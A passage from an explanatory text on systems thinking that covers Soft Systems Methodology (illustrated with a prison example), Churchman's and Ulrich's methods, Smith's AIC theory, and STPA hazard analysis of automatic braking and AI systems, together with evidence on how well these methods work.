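*Introducing Systems Approaches* (Reynolds and Holwell, 2020) makes a related distinction between a "difficulty" and a "mess". With a difficulty, people know roughly what an answer would look like. Fitting 200 family visits a week into a prison's visiting room is a difficulty, and a timetabling program could probably solve it. Deciding whether prisoners should have more visits is part of a mess, because the answer depends on the prison's aims.

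The prison is a standard example in this literature. *Soft Systems Methodology (SSM)* (2025), a guide from the Institute for Systems Engineering (IfSE), describes a real attempt to measure value for money in the prison service. Costs were fairly easy to assess, but nobody could assess value without knowing what a prison is for. Some people said it removes rights and privileges (punishment), some that it controls contact between offenders and the public (security), and some that it teaches society's norms (rehabilitation). Many combined these answers. Vanguard Method's *Peter Checkland*, an online profile, adds two descriptions from the systems writer Mike Jackson, "a system to deter" and a "university of crime".

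### Soft Systems Methodology

The group's failures with systems engineering led to Soft Systems Methodology (SSM). *Soft Systems Methodology* (Checkland and Poulter, 2010) describes it as a cycle in which people find out about the situation, build models of purposeful activity, use the models to question the situation, and decide on changes. They rarely do these in order. Discussing one model often reveals something nobody had asked about, so they find out more and build another.

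#### Finding out

The inquirers talk to people, read documents and sit in on meetings. They draw what they learn as a "rich picture", an informal sketch of the people, processes and disputes involved. They then show it to those people and ask what is wrong or missing.

They also list everyone with a stake in the outcome, whom Checkland and Poulter call issue owners. The client who asked for the study should be on this list, but never alone. For the prison, the client might be the Home Office, and the list would add prisoners, their families, officers, victims and people who live nearby. An issue owner need not be aware of an issue. In a study of a Liverpool community centre, the researchers treated the city's social services department as a possible owner before anyone there had seen a problem.

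A file of dated notes records the local culture, meaning the roles people play, the behaviour others expect of them, and the standards used to judge it. A second file records who has power and what gives it to them. At one consultancy, a manager dismissed a colleague's opinion because the colleague was "NKT", short for "never knew Tom". Tom was the firm's late founder, and although no organisation chart would have shown it, those who had known him still decided which changes could happen.

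#### Root definitions

A root definition describes one purposeful activity from one point of view. Many follow the pattern "do P by Q in order to achieve R", which covers what the system does (P), how (Q) and why (R). The inquirers check that a definition is complete by going through six elements, whose initials spell CATWOE. The security column below follows IfSE's example, in which a prison controls contact between offenders and the public by overseeing permitted contact and acting on what it finds. The rehabilitation column does the same for a system that prepares prisoners for a lawful life through education, treatment and help with resettlement, in order to reduce reoffending.

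| Element | Meaning | Security | Rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Those who benefit or suffer | Offenders and the public | Prisoners, their families and future neighbours |
| Actors | Those who do the work | Prison officers | Teachers, health staff and probation officers |
| Transformation | What changes, and into what | Uncontrolled contact becomes controlled | Unprepared prisoners become prepared |
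| Worldview | The belief that makes sense of the definition | Overseeing contact will control it | People with skills, treatment and a home offend less |
| Owner | Whoever could stop or change the system | The prison | The prison service |
| Environment | Constraints it takes as given | Home Office rules | Length of sentences, budget |

The transformation and the worldview matter most, and IfSE allows the other elements to be left out. Checkland warns of a common mistake with the transformation. The output must be the input in a changed state, so "need for food" can become "need for food met" but not "food". Similarly, the prisoner is the input to rehabilitation, which uses money and staff as resources.

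The worldview covers two beliefs, that the purpose is worth considering at all and that the chosen means will achieve it. Two people can agree that prisons should rehabilitate and still disagree about whether education achieves this. Evidence could in principle settle that disagreement, but not how much weight rehabilitation should have against punishment.

#### Models of purposeful activity

The inquirers next work out which activities the definition logically requires and which depend on which. Checkland and Poulter recommend between five and nine activities, plus some for monitoring the rest. Simple models for the two prison definitions might look like this:

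| | Security | Rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide which contacts each prisoner may have | Find out what each prisoner needs |
| 2 | Tell prisoners, visitors and staff | Agree a plan with the prisoner |
| 3 | Oversee visits, calls and letters | Provide education and treatment |
| 4 | Stop contacts that break the rules | Arrange work and housing before release |
| 5 | Look for contacts that escaped notice | Keep in touch after release |
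| Does it work? | Few forbidden contacts | Many prisoners leave with a job and a home |
| Does it waste resources? | Staff hours per visit | Cost per prisoner prepared |
| Does it serve the wider aim? | The public is safer | Fewer people reoffend |

The last three rows are SSM's standard measures of performance, called efficacy, efficiency and effectiveness. In Checkland and Poulter's example, a headache pill may cure the headache (efficacy) but cost too much (inefficiency), or hide the symptoms of a serious illness (ineffectiveness).

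In the security model, a family visit is a contact that officers must oversee, so more visits mean more work and risk. In the rehabilitation model, a visit may help a prisoner keep a home to return to. A ban on visits would improve the security figures and probably harm rehabilitation. Only the rehabilitation model covers the period after release. A study of value for money would therefore count different costs and benefits depending on which model it used.

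Neither model describes the actual prison, which does some of both and much else. In earlier sections, by contrast, a proof about the car was only as good as the match between the model and the car. In SSM, a model is good if it follows from its root definition and leads to useful questions. Checkland and Poulter found that managers had trouble with this. One distribution manager kept modelling his own department as it already worked, so he would have been comparing the department with itself.

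Practitioners draw this line differently. Brian Wilson, the lead author of IfSE's guide and a member of the original Lancaster department, combines several root definitions into a single "enterprise model" of what an organisation is required to do. Such a model typically has 200 to 300 activities, and analysts use it to work out what information the organisation needs. Checkland cites Sue Holwell's assessment that Wilson's approach is systems engineering with activity models added. That may be what a client needs once the main disagreements are settled, but a single agreed model makes them harder to reopen.

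#### Comparison with the situation

The group asks whether each activity in a model happens in reality, who does it, how, and who else could do it. For "arrange work and housing before release", they might learn that a charity does it one day a week without access to release dates, and that officers do not consider it part of the prison's job. Someone working from the security model would have had no reason to ask about this activity.

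Each model follows a single worldview, so nobody expects or wants the prison to match one completely, and a gap between the model and reality is not necessarily a fault. For example, the security model does not include education, but that is not a reason to close the prison's classrooms. People discuss the gaps, and this often brings out assumptions they had never stated.

Groups usually fill in a table of questions and answers, but Checkland and Poulter also describe less formal ways to use the models. At a publishing and printing company, the models just hung on the wall during meetings. At a chemical company that treated every plant start-up as if it were the first, the team wrote a story of how a start-up would go according to the model and compared it with what had happened at earlier ones. They found that a general model was useful for planning, although each start-up had features of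 its own.

#### Changes that people can accept

The discussion is meant to produce changes that are desirable according to the models and "culturally feasible", meaning that these particular people, with their history, could carry them out. Checkland and Poulter look for an accommodation, a version of the situation that people with different worldviews can live with, even if they don't all agree. For example, during the British miners' strikes of the 1970s, the two sides disagreed about pay but neither wanted to lose the mines to flooding, so union members went down every mine each day to keep the pumps running.

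For the prison, one accommodation might be evening video calls that officers can monitor. Families would have more contact, and officers could oversee it without searching visitors. An officer who believes in punishment and a teacher who believes in rehabilitation could both accept this without changing their minds. A proposal to let the charity run the visiting room might be just as desirable under the rehabilitation model but unacceptable to the officers.

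Structural changes are the easiest to order in an organisation, but they often achieve little without new procedures and attitudes. Checkland and Poulter count more than 20 restructurings that British governments imposed on the National Health Service after 1948. At the publishing and printing company, the publishers and printers had argued for years over issues such as where to print the magazines. A full merger would have been out of the question, but they accepted a small joint unit staffed part-time from both sides. Its new procedures gave them a reason to work together, and the chief executive hoped this would gradually change their attitudes.

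### Churchman's inquiring systems

SSM raises the question of what entitles a group to say that it has learned something. The American philosopher and management scientist C. West Churchman had examined this question in *The Design of Inquiring Systems* (1971). He described five types of inquiry, each named after a philosopher, and asked what counts in each as a guarantee that the results are knowledge. Suppose a ministry wants to know whether a prison's education programme works.

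A Leibnizian inquirer relies on logic. From premises such as "people with jobs offend less" and "education leads to jobs", the inquirer deduces that the programme reduces reoffending. This guarantees that the conclusions follow from the premises and do not contradict each other. The proofs in earlier sections are also deductions and have the same weakness, since a false premise can lead to a false conclusion.

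A Lockean inquirer treats what competent observers agree on as knowledge. For example, observers might all accept that 40 percent of a prison programme's participants were reconvicted within two years, compared with 50 percent of other prisoners. But they might all overlook that the programme admitted only well-behaved prisoners, who would have been reconvicted less often anyway.

A Kantian inquirer assumes that observations mean nothing without a framework for interpreting them, and so tries several. One model might explain offending as a response to lack of money and another as a result of addiction. The inquirer relies on how well the data fit one of the models to guarantee the conclusion. Using several models avoids dependence on a single framework, but all of them may be wrong.

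A Hegelian inquirer gets its guarantee from conflict between opposing views. One side makes the strongest case that the figures show education works, and the other argues that the same figures show only careful selection. An observer who hears both can see which assumptions each side depends on and may find a view that accounts for both. But if neither side mentions something important, the observer may miss it too.

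The last type takes its name from Edgar Singer, Churchman's teacher, and has no final guarantee. When observers agree, a Singerian inquirer measures more finely until they disagree again, then looks for other factors that would explain the difference. After agreeing on the reconviction rate, the ministry might ask whether reconviction measures offending or only getting caught, and then bring in the police, employers and families. Churchman called this "sweeping in". SSM is closest to this type, because its users expect every change to create a new situation that needs further inquiry.

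The process has to stop somewhere, or nobody would act. Whoever decides when to stop also decides which facts and which people to leave out.

### Ulrich's boundary questions

Werner Ulrich, who studied under Churchman, built a method called Critical Systems Heuristics around such decisions. Reynolds and Holwell date it to the late 1970s. Ulrich uses "boundary judgement" to mean a decision about which facts and whose interests count. For example, a study of prison costs makes a long sentence look cheaper if it leaves out children who go into care when a parent is locked up. The totals with and without the cost of that care may both be correct, and no accounting rule determines which one is relevant.

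Ulrich wrote twelve questions to bring these judgements into the open. Applied to the prison, they are roughly as follows:

| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Whose interests does the prison serve? What is its purpose? What would count as an improvement? |
| Control | Who can change that measure of improvement? Which resources do they control? Which conditions are beyond their control? |
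| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? What expertise do they contribute? What do people rely on as a guarantee of success? |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for those affected but not involved? What chance do they have to challenge the plans? Which worldview prevails? |

People answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. The prison may measure improvement by the number of escapes, while someone argues that it ought to use reoffending. The governor may choose the measure, while someone argues that Parliament ought to. Differences between the two answers give people specific points to argue about.

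Ulrich also wanted the questions to help people without technical training. A criminologist knows more about reoffending statistics than a prisoner's mother, but that knowledge does not show whose interests the study should have included. If the mother points out that the study ignored families, the criminologist cannot answer by appealing to expertise alone. But the questions do not entitle her to attend the meeting or oblige anyone there to reply.

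### Smith's Appreciation, Influence, Control

William E. Smith, who worked on the organisation of development projects at the World Bank, developed a theory called Appreciation, Influence, Control (AIC), which classifies an organisation's surroundings by how much power it has over them. The organisation can itself direct the things it controls. To influence things that depend on others, it can persuade or bargain with them. It can only appreciate the things that will affect it whatever it does, so it has to understand them and take them into account.

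A prison controls its staff rotas and classrooms. It can influence employers, landlords and the probation service, but cannot give them orders. It can only appreciate the unemployment rate, the sentencing laws and public opinion about crime. If the governor promises to reduce reoffending, success depends heavily on people and conditions the prison does not control.

Smith linked each area to a kind of purpose, with goals for what an organisation controls, values for its dealings with others, and ideals for the whole of its surroundings. He thought planners typically start with control and add the rest too late. For example, a prison that started with its classrooms, which it controls, might design a bricklaying course before finding out that no local builder hires former prisoners. In workshops based on his theory, participants begin with appreciation, sharing how they see the situation and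 what they would ideally want, without debating it. They then negotiate priorities with the others involved. Finally, the people who will do the work plan it.

SSM also uses "appreciation", but in a different sense. Checkland took the idea from Geoffrey Vickers, a lawyer and public official, who used it to mean noticing facts, judging them good or bad, and acting on those judgements. In Smith's theory, appreciation is also how people respond to things they cannot change.

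An item's category depends on the time frame and on who is classifying it. A prison cannot change sentencing law this year, but a minister can, and prison governors together might influence it over a decade. A group can still put an item in the wrong category, for example by assuming that employers will cooperate. Later writers adapted AIC for engineering, where it helps designers look for situations they have not foreseen.

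### What takes the place of proof?

Nobody can prove an accommodation correct the way SafeCap proves a property of a railway interlocking. Checkland does not expect a repeat of the inquiry to give the same result either, as a physics experiment can, because the people, their history and the situation will have changed, partly through the inquiry itself. But he thinks a believable story is not enough, since a novel can provide one.

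His standard, recoverability, lies between the two. The researchers state in advance which ideas they will use to interpret their findings and how they will use them, then record what they did and concluded. An outsider can then retrace the inquiry and say where they disagree. For example, a reader of the prison study could see that the researchers interviewed officers and teachers but no families, and could argue that the accommodation on video calls rests on a guess about what families want.

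A recoverable account shows how a group reached its conclusions, but those conclusions may still be wrong. The group also has to judge whether the change worked, and it can use the models' measures of performance as criteria. For the video calls, the group might check whether families use them, how much staff time they take, and whether more prisoners have somewhere to live on release. Checkland and Poulter admit that groups usually find it hard to say what would count as success, but agreeing on criteria before the change at least makes it harder to declare success regardless of the result.

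Judging the methodology itself is harder still. Checkland argued in 1972 that no one can prove it works. Users who report a success can't know they would have done worse without it, and users who report a failure may have used it badly. Any outcome depends on the methodology, the person using it and the situation together.

### How well does it work in practice?

*Clinical governance implementation in a selected teaching emergency department* cites John Mingers and Leroy White's judgement that SSM is the most widely used practical application of systems thinking. Checkland and Poulter refer to hundreds of studies and say they took part in more than 100 themselves. Wide use shows that people find a method worth trying, but popular management methods don't always work.

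*The use of Soft Systems Methodology in practice* (1992) is an early survey of how people use SSM. The researchers sent about 300 questionnaires to people who had come across the method, and nearly half replied. Most respondents described their own uses in detail, and most felt that these had succeeded. However, they were judging their own work, and people with a success to report may have been more likely to reply. *Soft OR and management practice* (1997) examined how far 349 members of a systems study group in Queensland's Department of Primary Industries had adopted SSM in their work. This avoids relying on scattered enthusiasts, but members of a systems group are hardly typical managers.

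Much of the later research concerns healthcare. *Improving the mental health care process in response to Covid-19 pandemic*, a study of a prison mental health division, includes a literature search that found 158 documents on SSM and health. The researchers kept 69 as relevant, and about 86 percent of these were case studies. A case study can show in detail how an inquiry led to a change, but usually can't show what would have happened without the inquiry. Unsuccessful inquiries are probably also less likely to be published.

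Augustsson, Churruca and Braithwaite (2020), in *Change and improvement 50 years in the making*, reviewed the use of SSM in healthcare because they thought too little research had examined how people applied it and with what results. They found that people had most often used it to understand and structure a problem. That is a benefit, but it falls short of the improvement that SSM's developers aim for. The reviewers already favoured SSM, having recommended it for managing change in healthcare a year earlier in *Re-energising the way we manage change in healthcare* (2019).

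Some researchers combine SSM with mathematical models. *A mixed methods approach for the identification and assessment of workforce innovations* describes how researchers in London spent 26 months talking to people involved in home healthcare and watching staff assign visits. They used SSM to understand the different views of the service and identify possible improvements, then used models to estimate how much each improvement might achieve. They also examined how ready the organisations were for change. Using both methods makes sense because a model can estimate how much travel time a new rota would save once people have agreed that travel time matters. However, this approach does not test whether SSM found better options than an ordinary series of meetings would have.

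### Criticisms and replies

#### Results that nobody can repeat

Two competent teams could study the same prison and recommend different changes. Checkland accepts and even expects this, because different people notice different things. He considers recoverability the right standard for situations that never occur twice. Mingers (2008), in *Reaching the Problems that Traditional OR/MS Methods Cannot Reach*, likewise calls soft methods "structured and rigorous but non-mathematical". A team that has to declare its worldviews and defend each activity in a model has less room for arbitrary conclusions than one that only holds a discussion.

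The reply is convincing for a single study, but it is a weaker reason not to compare many. A trial with hundreds of patients can show whether a drug helps on average, even though no two patients are the same and doctors can't know how a particular patient would have fared without it. Researchers could similarly assign some hospital wards to SSM and others to ordinary project meetings, then compare waiting times or staff turnover a year later.

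Such a trial would be difficult because each ward would adapt SSM to its own situation, so the wards would not all receive the same treatment. A ward may also decide during its inquiry that waiting times were the wrong thing to improve. Researchers could still choose in advance a few outcomes that nearly everyone cares about and record the others separately. Without such comparisons, most of the evidence that SSM works better than other ways of organising a discussion comes from the people who use it.

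#### Neglect of power

According to Vanguard Method's profile, Jackson and others object that SSM requires consensus but doesn't specify how to reach it, so powerful people can skew the outcome in their favour. Checkland and Poulter reject the claim that SSM requires consensus. They say they look for accommodation, that consensus is rare on anything important, and that careful readers of the original texts should know this. They also point to the file on power and the list of issue owners. They contrast this list with the view of a manager at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that its analysts serve a decision-maker who legitimately holds power.

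Replacing consensus with accommodation does not remove the problem, because people may "live with" an arrangement only because they have no alternative. Requiring changes to be culturally feasible also favours those who can block them. In British hospitals in the early 1970s, Checkland and Poulter found that no proposal succeeded without the support of senior doctors, so they advised securing that support first. The advice was realistic, but it meant that a change patients needed would probably not have survived the discussion if senior doctors disliked it. Checkland also concedes that people in many organisations do not feel secure enough to discuss power openly.

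He also replies that critics who call SSM "managerialist" or "conservative" confuse its principles with what particular people have done with them. A prisoners' charity could use the same models to challenge a governor. That is true, but if every bad outcome counts against the user and never against the methodology, no experience could show that the methodology needs to change. A fairer test would be whether its uses tend to favour the people who pay for them.

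*Declaring Worldviews in SSM for Sustainability Community Learning* (2026) describes a need for systems studies to include the wider community's concerns. Ulrich's questions are more direct, since people answering them must say who speaks for those affected and who decides. In a prison, though, the governor can still choose whether to invite the prisoners and whether to act on what they say.

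## How does systems-theoretic hazard analysis find what can go wrong?

Soft methods help people agree on what a system is for. The separate task of working out how it could hurt people is called hazard analysis, which for decades mostly meant looking for parts that might break.

Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook on hazard analysis gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident in which no component failed. The spacecraft slowed its descent with engines, which the software had to switch off as soon as sensors in the legs detected the landing. The sensors were so sensitive that unfolding the legs also set them off. This was normal behaviour for the sensors, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software switched off the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up.

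### Accidents as a control problem

In the early 2000s, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed an accident model for such cases called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this model, accidents result from inadequate control over a process, where "control" means anything that keeps behaviour within safe limits. Control can be lost when a brake breaks or when a working brake receives the wrong command. An operator controls a machine, a manager controls the operator's training and hours, and a regulator controls what the company may sell. Leveson analyses all three in the same way as software, since each gives instructions and depends on feedback about the results.

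The two most common older methods focus on failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the components, the ways each can fail and the consequences, then score each failure for severity, frequency and the chance of detecting it. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

Both methods suit a valve that sticks at a known rate. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that they do not suit AI systems, because software failures are systematic rather than random. A design flaw causes the same failure every time the same conditions occur, until someone changes the design. Two identical braking networks would therefore misread the same image in the same way, while two valves rarely stick at the same time by chance.

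System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method based on Leveson's model. It has four steps.

### Step 1: losses and hazards

The analysts first ask the system's stakeholders which losses they could not accept. For a car with automatic emergency braking, these might be death or injury, property damage, and loss of customers' trust. A cyclist and a car maker may well give different lists, so the disagreements that soft methods address can arise here too.

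The analysts then name the hazards, which Leveson and Thomas define as states of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions. They recommend no more than about ten. For the car, two are enough to show the method:

- H1: The car is too close to a person or object ahead to stop in time.
- H2: The car slows or stops where the traffic behind cannot avoid it.

Neither hazard mentions a component. "Brake failure" would be one cause of H1, and analysts who listed it as the hazard could easily overlook cases where the brakes work but receive no command. A hazard must also be something the designers can influence. The engineers of a nuclear power station, for example, can control whether radioactive material escapes but not the wind. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the car must always keep enough distance to stop".

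### Step 2: the control structure

Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. For the car, it might contain these relationships:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Manufacturer | Approve, restrict or recall a model | Test results, accident reports |
| Manufacturer | Braking software | Train, test and release versions | Data from cars on the road |
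| Driver | Braking system | Switch on, switch off, override | Warnings, the feel of the car |
| Braking software | Brakes | Brake with a given force | Obstacle distance from the learned detector, wheel speed |

The diagram shows which commands a controller can send, without assuming that they are carried out. Each controller also has a process model, its representation of what it controls. For the braking software, this includes the gap to the nearest obstacle, the car's speed and the grip of the road. A person's process model is usually called a mental model.

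Drawing the diagram can reveal problems immediately. If the manufacturer receives reports of crashes but not of near misses, for example, it may not learn that the detector overlooks pedestrians in rain until someone is hurt.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it when it is needed, gives it when doing so causes a hazard, gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The table shows these four ways for the braking command. The car is travelling at 20 m/s and, as in the earlier examples, can brake at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay, so it needs 35 metres to stop.

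| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The software does not command braking while a pedestrian is crossing 40 metres ahead | H1 |
| Provided wrongly | It commands full braking on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind | H2 |
| | It commands only 4 m/s² for an obstacle 40 metres ahead | H1 |
| Wrong timing | It commands full braking only 30 metres from a stationary car | H1 |
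| Wrong duration | It commands full braking 40 metres from a stationary car but releases the brakes after they have acted for one second | H1 |
| | It keeps the brakes on after the obstacle has gone, leaving the car stationary in a fast lane | H2 |

In the timing example, the car covers 10 metres before the brakes respond and hits the stationary car at about 9 m/s. In the first duration example, the car is 14 metres from the stationary car and still moving at 12 m/s when the brakes release.

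Every entry must include the context, because hard braking is dangerous in some situations and necessary in others. The context must describe the actual road, not the software's estimate of it. "No braking while a pedestrian is crossing" is an unsafe control action. "The detector reports a clear road" is a possible cause of that action, so it belongs in the next step. Reversing an entry gives a requirement, so the timing example becomes "at 20 m/s, the software must command full braking before the gap to a stationary obstacle falls below 35 metres".

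The same categories apply to people's decisions. A regulator might fail to order a recall, order the wrong one, order one months late, or lift a restriction too soon.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". This is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command can only be wrong in its content, timing or duration. But complete categories do not guarantee that analysts will think of every dangerous situation within them.

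### Step 4: loss scenarios

In the last step, the analysts explain how each unsafe control action could occur and how a correct command could fail to have its intended effect. Possible causes include broken parts, such as a camera that loses power or a brake line that leaks, as well as flawed rules, conflicting commands from another controller, and process models that do not match reality.

Leveson and Thomas give an example of a mistaken process model from aircraft braking. The measured wheel speed may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid function is working. The automatic brake controller may then register the aircraft as stopped and not command braking, although the aircraft is still rolling along the runway.

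In the car, the process model depends on the learned detector, and it could be wrong for several reasons:

- **Incorrect feedback:** A low sun washes out the camera image, and the detector reports a clear road.
- **Misinterpreted feedback:** The detector reports a pedestrian but changes its classification from one image to the next, so the braking software discards the reports as noise.
- **Late feedback:** The detector takes an extra half-second to process a crowded scene.
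- **Missing feedback:** No sensor measures the road's grip, so the software assumes 8 m/s² on a wet road that allows only 4. It starts braking at 35 metres but needs 60.

These scenarios call for different remedies. Retraining the detector might help with the low sun, but it would do nothing about the wet road.

A driver's mental model can also be wrong. In 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance feature, hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) cites the US National Transportation Safety Board's finding that the car's control system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing its path. The Board also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and rely too heavily on the automation. The system could therefore contribute to the crash without malfunctioning,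 because it relied on the driver to respond to a situation he may have expected it to handle.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Dobbe argues that safety belongs to the whole socio-technical system, which includes the technology, the people who use it and the institutions around it, so developers cannot make an AI system safe by improving the model alone. One of his examples is software that predicts where crimes will occur. Even if developers correct the model for bias, police who already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily will still make more arrests there, and those arrests can become training data for the next model.

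Following Leveson, Dobbe lists four conditions for adequate control. The controller needs a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. He applies them to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The Dutch data protection authority concluded that officials had used a risk classification system. In Dobbe's analysis, the system could affect decisions, but it relied on illegitimate inputs, included no model of what a false accusation does to a family, and had no safeguards. A more accurate classifier would have produced fewer false accusations, but it would not have given families who were still wrongly accused a way to contest the accusation.

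Proofs about components are still useful on this view. If the braking software must act before the gap falls below 35 metres, someone has to show that it does. Deciding where to draw the system's boundary is harder. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts that the designers can at least partly control, but a software developer has little control over police patrols. Dobbe proposes extending the analysis to the institutions that can control such conditions and giving them responsibility for the hazards, which only works if they accept it.

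### Applications to AI

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems. The first warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, the second learns how much insulin to give a person with diabetes, and the third turns text into images for artists' storyboards. The lead author gathered information from publications and developers, and also held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants for the image generators. The team drew three control diagrams for each system, covering stages such as data collection, model development and use.

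The most common unsafe control actions were malfunctions, such as an insulin pump releasing too little insulin. Some came from poor design decisions or misuse. For example, the team preparing the sepsis data might include clinical variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. The model could then score well in tests by repeating what doctors suspected, without warning them any earlier. Others came from poor communication, such as developers receiving the wrong safety requirements.

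In all three cases, one cause was missing feedback between teams, for example when developers trained a model on a dataset that another group had collected earlier and had no way to report problems to that group. Inspecting the finished model would not reveal that the feedback was missing.

Rismani and colleagues found that the four steps needed only a few adaptations for AI, mainly a broader range of losses, such as loss of privacy or creativity. They note that developers control a model's training data and design but not what it learns, so it is difficult to draw a system boundary around the model. They do not claim that their list of scenarios is exhaustive.

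*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) presents DeepSTPA, which extends STPA by adding the development process and the finer functions of the learned component to the control structure. In the developers' own comparison, DeepSTPA found hazards that standard STPA missed, but it took longer and was more complex. The developers consider this unsurprising because a more detailed diagram contains more control actions to examine. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to the most advanced general-purpose AI and concluded that it can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

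### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas, who helped develop STPA, write that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Results in other studies are more mixed.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, each time on a different system. The systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The averages were:

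| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported safety requirements | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Minutes per task | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA took 23 percent longer than FMEA, but its share of the requirements was 36 percent higher. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the figures in the first row "recall", but the three figures add up to 100 percent, so STPA's 44 percent is its share of the combined output, not of all the requirements that exist. A longer list therefore gets a higher score. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and each average comes from only three group reports. The sessions lasted two hours, so some STPA groups may have run out of time.

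*A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* summarises further comparisons. Two studies of autonomous ships concluded that STPA was the method that could cover the most important hazards. A study of automatic braking in cars compared four methods, including STPA and FMEA, and found advantages and disadvantages in each. Some researchers recommend using STPA together with an older method. That seems sensible for a car, where FMEA can use known failure rates for the brake hardware and STPA can examine how the software, the driver and the manufacturer interact.

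The evidence on cost is mixed too. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects that, if known in advance, would probably have let the company prevent at least four major incidents. By contrast, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats cost as the main obstacle to wider use and describes a tool in which a language model carries out STPA. The tool's developers then applied STPA to the tool itself. The hazards they found included a report being emailed before anyone had resolved its validation errors, and a falsified system description steering the analysis.

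### Do different analysts get the same results?

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) examined whether analysts get the same results when they repeat an analysis, and how well those results match a benchmark. STPA identified more risks than the two other systems-based methods in the study, but this does not necessarily make it more accurate. All three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them.

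*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2024) also measured agreement between analysts, using 30 experts, 180 hours of analysis and 360 comparisons. Agreement was again weak to moderate. The study included CAST, which investigators use after an accident and which is based on the same accident model as STPA, but it did not test STPA itself. STPA analysts may agree even less, because they have to imagine accidents that have not happened.

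McCormack, Read and Hulme's *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* reports a more favourable result for STPA. It compared four methods with a benchmark analysis of a hypothetical workplace. STPA identified the largest share of the benchmark risks and had the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But each method had only one analyst, so the result may reflect differences between the analysts more than differences between the methods.

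A manufacturer could have several teams analyse the same braking system separately and combine their lists. STPA makes this easier because analysts trace each requirement to an unsafe control action, a hazard and a loss. If two lists differ, the teams can see whether they considered different losses, drew different diagrams or thought of different situations. As with Checkland's recoverability, finding the source of a disagreement doesn't establish which team is right.

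### No probabilities and no complete list

STPA gives engineers safety requirements and scenarios for designing tests. They can turn some of the requirements into precise specifications for formal tools, as with the 35-metre rule. The method does not produce an accident probability, because analysts assume the worst conditions without estimating how often they occur. The results can include both camera images that wash out whenever the sun is low and a once-in-a-century coincidence, without showing which is more likely.

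A manufacturer with hundreds of scenarios therefore needs another way to decide which to address first. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* examines a radiotherapy system that adapts the treatment as it is delivered. The analysts gave priority to scenarios that resembled the department's recent experience or suggested a gap in its precautions. They acknowledge that this ranking was subjective, that other departments cannot rely on it, and that they may have overlooked some scenarios.

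No one can prove that an STPA list is complete, even if the four categories are. For example, needless braking behind the lorry with the striped barrier belongs under "provided wrongly", but analysts can list it only if someone has thought of such a lorry.

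## How have systems inquiry and formal development been combined for learned components?

Engineers can only prove requirements that have been written down, and hazard analysis misses dangers that nobody has thought of. Haider Al-Shareefy, Michael Butler and Thai Son Hoang at the University of Southampton have developed a series of questions to help engineers think of more dangers. Butler and Hoang also belong to a second Southampton group, which turns the results of hazard analysis into Event-B models and proves properties of them. Engineers could use the questions to find hazards and then use Event-B to prove the resulting requirements, but no published example appears to do both for a learned component.

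### Adapting AIC to machines

The questions are based on William Smith's theory, which classifies an organisation's surroundings by whether the organisation can control, influence or only appreciate them. Al-Shareefy and colleagues apply this classification to machines, people and the physical environment. To prompt ideas, they treat every system, even a laser beam or the weather, as if it had one primary purpose.

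In one of their examples, a drone's guidance software controls the flight controller because it sets that controller's priorities directly. The software influences the propellers because it can affect them only through the flight controller. The flight controller appreciates the wind because it must allow for the wind but cannot change it.

### Eight questions about an aircraft's camera

In *An AIC-based approach for articulating unpredictable problems in open complex environments*, Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024) applied the method to an aircraft that uses a camera to avoid collisions. A neural network searches the images for other aircraft, called intruders, and the system then recommends a manoeuvre. An architect, the engineer responsible for the overall design, answers eight questions, each with a short prompt. The format comes from chain-of-thought prompting, a technique for making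 language models work through a problem in steps, but here the architect does the reasoning.

The table shows the questions in simplified form, with the main answers for the camera system:

| | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which behaviour is unsafe? | Two or more aircraft come into unplanned contact in flight |
| 2 | Which systems contribute to it? | The camera system, the aircraft carrying it and the intruder |
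| 3 | Which of their actions make it unsafe? | The network fails to detect the intruder |
| 4 | What is each system's primary purpose? | To detect intruders reliably (later changed) |
| 5 | What must it influence? | The pilot's decisions, by making the pilot more aware of the surroundings |
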